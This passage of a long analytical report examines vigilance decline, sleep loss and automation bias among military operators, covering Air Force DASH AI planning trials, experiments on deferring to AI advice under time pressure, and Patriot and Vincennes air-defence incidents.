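A third explanation is that people lose motivation. They continually weigh watching against thinking about other things, and after half an hour without a signal, watching seems less worthwhile. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite new experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance, which is hard to explain if people had run out of a mental resource. They conclude that no single theory covers the evidence.

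These theories lead to conflicting advice. If the analyst is overloaded, commanders should give her less to do, but if she is bored, less work will worsen her performance. One experiment found that performance declined least at a moderate workload, but a later one did not reproduce this. Crews at a busy air defence post and on an empty desert road may well need opposite remedies.

### Missing a signal or hesitating to report it

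Signal detection theory separates two reasons why an analyst might report fewer launchers after an hour. She may have become worse at telling a launcher from an empty scene, or she may still tell them apart as well as before but want more evidence before reporting one.

Suppose each image gives her some amount of evidence that a launcher is present. The evidence varies around an average μ₀ for empty scenes and a higher average μ₁ for scenes with a launcher, with the same standard deviation σ in both cases. Her sensitivity is

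d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ.

She reports a launcher when the evidence exceeds a cutoff k, her response criterion. If μ₀ = 0 and σ = 1, she detects a share Φ(d′ − k) of the launchers and wrongly reports a launcher in a share Φ(−k) of the empty scenes. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The figures below are invented to show how different changes can produce the same loss.

| Analyst's state | d′ | k | Launchers detected | Empty scenes reported |
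|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| More cautious | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Less sensitive | 1.5 | 1 | 69% | 16% |
| Not looking 18% of the time | 2 | 1 | 69% | 13% |

Detection falls from 84 to 69 per cent in all three tired states, so a commander who counts only missed launchers cannot tell them apart, even though each needs a different remedy. An analyst who has become too cautious needs a reason to report doubtful cases, such as a colleague who will take a second look without blaming her for false alarms. An analyst who has lost sensitivity needs rest or a clearer image. Encouraging her to report doubtful cases would not help her distinguish launchers from empty scenes, and she would only report more of both. An analyst who has stopped looking needs something to bring her eyes back to the screen.

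Researchers have argued since 1963 about which of these happens. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions that found a loss of sensitivity in most of them, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.71. But lapses can look like lost sensitivity. Putting the last row of the table into the standard formula gives a d′ of about 1.6, even though the analyst sees perfectly well whenever she looks.

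On easy tasks, too, greater caution can look like a loss of sensitivity. Caution should reduce both false alarms and detections, but if people made hardly any false alarms to begin with, only detections can fall, and the formula gives a lower sensitivity. One experiment avoided this problem by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a list that also included other animals and everyday objects. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted every word, but it held steady when they compared the targets only with the other animals, which people did sometimes mistake for targets.

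A newer method varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people report it. Greater caution shifts the whole curve sideways, a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its top end, because people miss even obvious signals. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026) applied this method to 356 people judging the distance between two small probes on a noisy screen, 40 times a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to provoke a loss of sensitivity, but they found decisive evidence against one. Instead, people became more cautious and lapsed more often.

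That is strong evidence for one kind of task, and Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement in a continuous performance task*. Klein and Feltmate still think lost sensitivity shouldn't be ruled out for every task. The newer results are fairly good news for militaries, since it should be easier to change what an analyst reports, or to get her to look, than to restore her sensitivity.

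Growing caution may even be sensible. People tend to start a watch expecting more signals than they get, then lower their expectations to match what they see. If launchers are rare, demanding more evidence before reporting one reduces the total number of errors. This is a bad policy only because missing a launcher is far worse than checking an empty field. The analyst learns during the watch how often launchers appear, but not how much worse a miss would be.

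Fatigue also slows people down. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements in the Magnitude of the Vigilance Decrement*, tracked the eyes of students who played air traffic controllers for 40 minutes. Over time, the students paused longer between looking at one item and the next, and between looking and responding. Performance declined more steeply on a task that relied on memory than on one that did not, but only when the researchers counted late answers as wrong. A tired operator may therefore reach the right answer after the deadline, which is as bad as never reaching it when a ship is under missile attack.

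### Lack of sleep

Rest breaks cannot replace sleep. The usual test of sleepiness is the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people press a button as soon as a timer appears. Researchers count responses slower than half a second as lapses; a rested person responds in less than a quarter of a second. Even a three-minute version of the test detects the effect of a short night's sleep.

Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, limited 35 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours of sleep a night for two weeks, and kept another 13 awake for three nights. By the end, those who got six hours or less a night performed as badly on some tests as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Yet they rated themselves only slightly sleepy, which suggests that commanders cannot rely on tired people to report that they are unfit for duty.

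Many service members get about that much sleep. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Military Readiness* (2024) that they consistently describe getting six hours or less a night. In *Navy Readiness* (2021), the GAO found that only 14 per cent of the Navy's surface ship officers got adequate sleep, and that 67 per cent got five hours or less. These figures are self-reported and therefore approximate, but the shortfall is too large to be explained by rounding.

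The Navy had already changed its rules after the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collided with merchant ships in 2017, killing 17 sailors. Fatigue was one of several contributing factors. On some ships, sailors had worked five hours on watch and ten off. A sailor who started at midnight would start again at three in the afternoon and then at six the next morning, so her body never settled into a rhythm. The new policy favoured watches at the same hours every day, but the GAO found that ships applied it unevenly and often sailed with fewer people than their workload required. Regular watch hours do little to reduce fatigue when sailors have to do missing colleagues' work after their watches.

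Sleep loss may also change how officers weigh a decision. In *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, Olsen and colleagues (2010) gave 71 Norwegian officer cadets written moral dilemmas, once when rested and once when short of sleep during exercises. When tired, the cadets reasoned much less from principles and relied more on rules. Field exercises also involve exertion and discomfort, so sleep loss may not explain all of the change, and the cadets did not have to act on their answers. The result is still worrying for decisions such as whether a strike would do excessive harm to civilians, where a rule rarely gives the answer. Crew fatigue also played a part in some mistaken shootdowns of aircraft.

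### Convoys, repairs and night planning

Driving in a convoy at night is a vigilance task, because the driver follows the same tail lights for hours and must brake when the vehicle ahead does something unexpected. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an estimate that inattention causes almost a third of fatal road accidents. In *Military Vehicles* (2021), the GAO counted 3,753 non-combat accidents involving Army and Marine Corps tactical vehicles between 2010 and 2019. These accidents killed 123 service members, and the GAO listed driver inattention among the most common causes. Drivers can be inattentive without being tired, so the figures don't show how many of these accidents more sleep would have prevented.

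A mechanic who inspects rotor blades for cracks is also looking for a rare signal. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1977 review of about 30 studies, roughly half of them from industry, which found that people almost always became stricter about what they would report as time passed. For the mechanic, that means letting more doubtful parts through. She also gets little feedback, because a blade with a crack she missed may not fail for months, and by then nobody will connect the failure with an inspection she did in the fourth hour of a night shift.

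A supply planner has plenty to do and isn't waiting for a signal, so the clock experiments have little bearing on her work. The research on sleep is more relevant. Suppose she is allocating fuel at four in the morning and sends 40,000 litres to the wrong depot. The trucks leave at six, and a unit runs out of fuel the next day. Commanders often set the pace of this work, and if they held the convoy until noon, someone who had slept could check the plan at eight.

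### What automation relieves and what it creates

Machines can take over much of this work. Software can check the fuel allocation as reliably at four in the morning as at noon, and trucks that automatically follow a lead vehicle need fewer drivers. Image-recognition software still makes mistakes, but not from fatigue, because it applies the same cutoff to its last image as to its first.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can leave people with work they do badly. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave her the tasks they do not know how to automate and ask her to watch the machine in case it fails. Mackworth had shown that even highly motivated people are bad at watching for rare events. Her skills also fade from lack of use, yet she has to take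 over when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than before. If designers add an alarm, someone still has to notice when it stops working. The most reliable systems may therefore need the best-trained operators, because those operators get the least practice.

McGarry, Neilson and colleagues (2023), several of them from the US Naval Research Laboratory, also note in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* that automation has turned many active operators into passive observers, much like the wartime radar crews.

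Even software that works well can leave a person with a wearying job. Suppose it scans 10,000 images, one of which shows a real threat. It detects 95 per cent of threats and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the harmless images. The expected number of alerts is

1 × 0.95 + 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.95 + 99.99 ≈ 101.

Suppose software detects 95 per cent of threats and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless images. If only one image in 10,000 shows a threat, only about 1 alert in 100 deserves a response, because harmless images outnumber threats 9,999 to 1. If 100 of the 10,000 images showed threats, the same software would give about 95 real alerts and 99 false ones, so nearly half would be worth acting on. Testing a system on images with plenty of launchers can therefore make it look far more useful than it will be over ordinary countryside.

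The software still saves the analyst many hours of work. At 30 seconds an image, she would need about 83 hours to look at all 10,000 images, but she can look at the 101 flagged ones in about 50 minutes. That is long enough for her attention to fall, and she now knows that nearly every alert is false. If she detects 84 per cent of the threats she sees, as in the fresh state in the table, she and the software together catch about 80 per cent of all threats. If she becomes more reluctant to report a threat and detects 69 per cent, they catch about 66 per cent. These figures assume that images that are hard for the software are no harder than usual for her, which is probably optimistic.

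She might make the opposite mistake and, through automation bias, accept whatever the software flags. She also never sees the 5 per cent of threats that raise no alert.

Computer security analysts already work like this. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (2023) describes them sorting through large numbers of alerts about possible intrusions, most of them false, in long, monotonous shifts. Cutting false alarms would help them more than a slightly better detection rate. In the example above, reducing the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would leave about 11 alerts instead of 101. But a stricter cutoff would usually make software, like an analyst, miss more threats unless its sensitivity also improved.

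### Recovering some of the loss

Rotation is the simplest remedy, but it is expensive because it requires more staff. Watching one screen around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes three people a day. If each alternates half an hour on with half an hour off, as in Mackworth's most successful condition, it takes six, not counting cover for leave and illness. A force can save money by giving people other duties in their half hours off, but Mackworth's participants were resting, so his result does not show that an analyst would recover as well while doing paperwork.

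Feedback also helps. In an 18-minute experiment, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) found that measured sensitivity fell by an effect size of 1.09 in people without feedback and 0.40 in people with it. Those with feedback also became less cautious over time than the others. This feedback isn't available on a real watch, because nobody else has seen the launcher that an analyst misses.

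Supervisors can work around this by inserting test images with known answers, as airport security does with pictures of weapons in luggage. These also make signals more common, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who train with frequent signals continue to detect more of them after signals become rare. Frequent signals also lead to more false alarms, so the analyst needs a quick way to find out whether an image was a test before anyone launches a drone.

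People detect more signals when the display makes them stronger, shows them for longer (up to about four seconds) or adds a sound. In one experiment, people who trained for several hundred trials, until they recognised targets automatically, showed no decline over the watch. Such training probably works best for targets that always look alike, and an enemy who knows this will try to disguise his launchers.

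Caffeine is cheaper than any of these. Lieberman and colleagues (2002) tested it on 68 US Navy SEAL trainees after 72 hours with almost no sleep, and it improved their vigilance and reaction times but not their marksmanship. Caffeine only delays the need for sleep, and a dose late in a shift can disrupt the sleep that follows.

Engineers have also tried to detect failing attention directly. Kamrud, Borghetti and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models*, trained software to recognise the vigilance decrement from electrical signals on the scalp, in people and on a task that were new to it. The software was right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If its errors were spread evenly between alert and inattentive operators, a commander who relieved everyone it flagged would relieve more than a third of the alert ones.

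## Experiments on people deciding with AI under time pressure

An officer who is short of time or sleep can get help from software that recommends what to do. The US Air Force has measured how quickly such software produces plans and how good the plans are. Political scientists and computer scientists have tested what people do when a machine's advice is wrong, but the people they tested were seldom soldiers.

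### The Air Force's planning trials

At the Air Force's two-week DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) events in Las Vegas, software developers build planning tools and military crews test them on simulated battles. At the first event, in April 2025, crews worked through one scenario unaided and then similar ones with the tools. They had to decide what they could do about something on the battlefield, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the machines made errors about as often as people. Practice on the unaided scenario may explain part of the gain in speed, but hardly all of it.

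DASH 2, held that summer, tested AI tools for choosing the best available weapon for each target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times more options than human teams, and were about as accurate. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

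Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was less enthusiastic about the plans' quality than the official account. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him saying that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". People had written three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI ten in about eight seconds, but some of the AI's plans contained subtle errors, such as a sensor that didn't suit the weather. Claude and the official account may both be right, because matching human accuracy is a low standard if hurried people often get the problem wrong, as the next trial suggested they do.

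In DASH 3, held in September 2025, American, Canadian and British crews and AI tools from seven teams drew up fuller plans, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

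The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and in its account it doesn't define "viable", name the scorers or say whether they knew which plans came from machines. Presumably a viable plan was one that a force could carry out with the aircraft, fuel and time it had. The Air Force also leaves out how many plans the scorers judged and how the other tools did. The missing results matter because it compares the best of several tools with people in general, and the best crew may have done much better than 48 per cent. The reported speeds don't quite agree either. Henley also quotes a figure of "up to 90%" faster, but 90 per cent off 19 minutes leaves nearly two minutes.

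Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The Air Force had deliberately set the crews unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, and given them an hour. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reworked the data and documents so that its software could read them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

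The simulation also handled weather crudely, with staff announcing airfield closures and delays manually, so the trial may not have exposed the kind of error Claude had described.

Crews would probably do better on familiar work, but wars also produce unfamiliar problems, where software that retains a whole briefing has an advantage. The tools were hastily built prototypes, and AI has improved a good deal since 2025, so the machine results may understate how well current tools would perform.

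The Air Force has published less about the trials it held in 2026. In May it linked three tools, which proposed actions, matched weapons to them and built plans around the result. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends matched the previous successes but that analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes, though the team had also had a week's practice. According to Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the crews also served as expert evaluators and gave feedback to developers sitting right behind them. This helps developers improve the software, but it makes the crews less independent as judges of the tools.

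Another round followed in July. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes ambiguous problems with no perfect answer but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

Someone still has to check the plans, however fast they are produced. At two minutes each, an officer would need 20 minutes to check the ten plans from DASH 2, which is longer than people took to write three plans themselves. She can save time by checking fewer plans or by skimming, but subtle errors take expertise and attention to find. An airman who knows too little about electronic warfare to plan it is also unlikely to notice a mistake in the machine's plan for it. The published DASH results do not show how often crews caught the tools' errors.

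### Cadets and wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) directly tested how people respond to wrong advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university.

Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile by comparing their wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

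Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice. In the harder rounds, a feature was completely hidden, so participants could not check the answer themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to a correct recommendation | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
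| Adjusted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all these trials, including those in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. Counting only the trials with wrong advice roughly doubles the rates, because about half of the advice was right. The last row gives the researchers' estimates for those trials, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

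Kahn and colleagues describe the 45 per cent figures as algorithm aversion, but the figures are probably much too high. The trial counts suggest that they include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers were as accurate in the real rounds, about 200 of the cadets' 229 "rejections" and 410 of the public's 718 came from people who already agreed with the advice. Real rejections would then make up about 6 per cent of the cadets' trials and 19 per cent of the public's. These estimates are rough, and the public had more mistakes to correct, but the two groups may have differed far more than the published rates suggest. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's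 first answer.

The practice scores also complicate the finding on automation bias. With two possible answers, a score of 52 per cent is hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following a system she has been told "has undergone extensive testing", even if it turns out to be wrong. But the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

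Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The matched members of the public hardly responded to the description. An officer should give more weight to a well-tested system, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. Cadets may therefore be just as easily swayed by a manufacturer's false claim about testing.

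West Point's training may explain why cadets did better, but the experiment can't prove it because cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets were also volunteers, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues rightly reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, but people's willingness to listen to an AI could well have changed in those years. The cadets were students earning a little course credit, with no lives at stake. The test also left out errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert, such as when an analyst misses a threat that the software didn't flag.

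The data on the public came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024), a study of 9,000 adults. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make officers defer to it more, and only further training would make them defer less.

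However, the curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measures how easily people were persuaded, not how often they were misled. People changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and better-hidden aircraft, so the effect of the time limit cannot be isolated.

### Does less time make people defer more?

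In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) varied the time pressure on the same task. Participants played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown for each patient, although nothing happened when it reached zero.

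In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without time pressure. Those who saw the AI's advice together with the question followed poor advice 51 per cent of the time without time pressure and 56 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked under time pressure kept hurrying after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which each of 316 people worked under only one condition, and this time the pressure significantly increased reliance on poor advice.

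The lingering haste may matter for militaries because crews who train for imposed deadlines might still rush when they can set their own pace.

In the second experiment, participants under time pressure relied less on poor advice when they had to give their own answer before seeing it. But answering first also took longer. Under time pressure in the first experiment, participants took 56 seconds a puzzle when they answered first, compared with 39 when they did not. The extra 17 seconds are nearly as long as the entire 20-second target reviews reported from Gaza.

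Experts also lean on the machine more when they are hurried. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate what share of the cells in tissue images were tumour cells. They did so once alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate, with a time limit on half of the images. One way to measure reliance in such a task is

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|),

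where I is the person's initial estimate, A the AI's and F the final one. A pathologist who first says 40 per cent, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 50 has a reliance of 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. Zero would mean that she ignored the AI, and one that she adopted its answer.

Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement about 7 per cent of the time. The time limit didn't make this happen more often, but it made the errors larger because the pathologists moved further towards the AI's answer. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had felt confident when working alone. Those who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with a machine is reassuring. The AI still improved accuracy overall and reduced the harm done by the time limit.

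Other results are less consistent. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that people under time pressure used AI advice less appropriately and were slightly less accurate. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which reliance fell. Swaroop and colleagues cite work suggesting that the direction of the effect depends on the task and on when the pressure begins. Reading advice takes time, so someone with only a few seconds may go with her first impression.

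*Offloading Score* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance "robust", citing work by both Swaroop's and Rosbach's groups. That overstates their findings. In its own experiment, 40 people had either one hour or four to build a web application, to test a new measure of reliance. The test relied on the assumption that the hurried group would rely on AI more, so its result is not independent evidence that hurry has this effect. Overall, time pressure probably makes people defer somewhat more to AI when its advice arrives before they have formed a view, and experience and confidence in their own judgement offer some protection.

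Deferring to a machine under time pressure can be sensible. In the earlier drift-diffusion example, hurrying cut an operator's accuracy from 88 to 73 per cent. If her software is right 80 per cent of the time, she should trust her own judgement when she has about three seconds and the software's when she has one. But if she always follows the software, she approves all of its mistakes, so requiring her approval no longer protects anyone from them.

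### How many machines one person can supervise

Time also runs short when one person supervises many machines. In the early 2000s the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs each time she attends to it. If a drone can search alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of her time, fan-out is (120 + 20)/20 = 7. After she has spent 20 seconds on each of the seven drones, the first needs her again.

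This leaves her no spare time, and it works only if the drones need her attention one at a time. If all seven spot a possible launcher at once, the last one waits two minutes. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. If a drone typically waits 20 seconds for attention, fan-out falls to 120/(20 + 20) + 1 = 4.

Designers can raise the number of drones one operator can handle by making the drones more independent or the interactions shorter. Cutting the interaction from 20 seconds to 5 raises the original fan-out from 7 to 25. But driving research suggests that five seconds is barely enough to understand an unfamiliar situation, so the operator might be able to respond to 25 drones without having time to judge what any of them is about to attack.

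Swarm trials avoid the limit by having the person direct robots in groups. OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, held its final field exercise at Fort Campbell in 2021. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues used body sensors there to estimate the workload of people who each supervised a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground vehicles. Their workload often exceeded the researchers' threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions.

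These commanders assigned tasks to groups of vehicles that carried no live weapons. A commander who instead had to approve every attack by 100 armed drones would face 200 decisions an hour, or one every 18 seconds, if each drone found a possible target twice an hour. That would leave no time to direct the swarm. One person can supervise 100 robots, but probably can't exercise meaningful judgement over every attack if the robots find targets often.

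### From the screen to the battlefield

These experiments are better at comparing conditions than at predicting how often officers will make mistakes in war. When researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a time limit, they can attribute a difference between the groups to the limit, at least for that task. But the error rates depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

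In the West Point experiment, about half of the advice was wrong, and cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time. If a military system made 1,000 recommendations and 30 were wrong, officers who followed wrong advice at the same rate would approve two or three of the 30. That estimate is probably too optimistic. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If officers approved 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations, they would approve 24. Better software would still reduce the total number of errors, but officers would catch a smaller share of those that remained.

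In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, people who stood to lose money spent 40 per cent longer on their first decision and 10 per cent longer considering the AI's advice, but they used the advice less well and were less accurate overall. Higher stakes might therefore make officers more careful without improving their decisions, and a crew facing an incoming missile could not take the extra time.

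The West Point researchers chose at random when the advice would be wrong, but in war an enemy would design decoys to fool both the software and the person checking it. Officers also work under orders, and Kahn and colleagues point out that a procedure that requires staff to trust a system more than it deserves could produce bad decisions even if no individual is prone to automation bias.

The Air Force could answer some of these questions with the crews and scenarios it already uses for DASH. It could plant known errors in a small share of the machine's plans, randomly vary how long crews have to review each plan, and publish how many errors the crews catch.

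## Air defence and nuclear warning, where missile flight time sets the deadline

Air defence crews have already faced something like that test in combat. Their systems have shown them wrong or confusing tracks, they have had minutes or seconds to notice, and official inquiries have reconstructed what they did. These cases can't show how often crews miss a mistake, because nobody planted the errors at random. But the crews were handling live weapons and believed they had to decide before a missile or an attacking aircraft arrived.

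### Why air defences have automatic modes

If 12 missiles reach a warship within a minute and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, she can approve only six. Navies dealt with this problem decades ago by letting the machine fire. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles without further orders once the crew has enabled it. Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, can also fire automatically at radar contacts that meet conditions the crew entered beforehand, such as speed, height and direction.

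The crew still decide whether to switch on the automatic mode, which in crowded airspace may be the most important decision they make. They also set its limits, for example by excluding everything above a certain height, and can hold fire if someone notices a mistake in time.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes human control of Patriot, the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, had worked with the system for more than 35 years. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, and can abort the interceptor in flight in both.

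The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hardly anything else flies that high, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly jets and airliners. Hawley calls its logic brittle, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. The automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode.

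In the 1991 Gulf War, Scuds came in too fast for Patriot crews to manage each step of an interception. Hawley argues that apparent success then made the Army complacent, and that it came to rely on the automatic mode while reducing crews' training and experience. He had set out the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. Twelve years later, a specialist who had investigated Patriot's mistakes in Iraq told him that the paper had predicted all of them.

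### Patriot in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew checked the track with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft automatically answer a coded radio signal, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from the wrong classification to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes.

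Most of the safeguards had failed before that minute began. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of nearby aircraft. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types that exist worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met them as it came in to land.

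The crew did check the computer's answer, but the check was not independent. They relied on the missing IFF reply, which the computer had also used as one of the signs that the track was a missile, so one broken transponder led to both the warning and its apparent confirmation. Automation bias alone therefore does not explain the error, though Hawley lists over-reliance on the system as a major cause.

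The British inquiry also found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The crew couldn't have known that, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them.

Commanders responded by leaving batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything could fire. A few days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to be ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F-18 near where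 the ballistic missile should have been, and the pilot died.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. The extra human step failed because the officer did not know or had forgotten what his order would do.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a unit can get permission, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one.

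Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing told crews to operate the system manually and warned against "autonomous fire units". The term probably means batteries cut off from headquarters, like the one that shot down the Tornado, rather than machines that choose their own targets. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets.

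Hawley is more pessimistic about what a greater human role can achieve. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and that no one can reasonably be expected to supervise a complex system reliably. The general who asked for his help described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when something unexpected happened.

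### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Unlike the Patriot crews, who believed a computer that was wrong, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread largely correct data on 3 July 1988. The ship, which carried Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation, which could compare the crew's memories with the ship's recorded data.

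The ship's radar picked up the Airbus within about a minute of take-off, roughly 47 nautical miles away, and a sailor received a civilian code from its transponder. He checked a list of airline flights but missed this one, which was running 27 minutes late. About three minutes after take-off, he also reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and someone announced an F-14. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still pointed at the airport instead of following the airliner.

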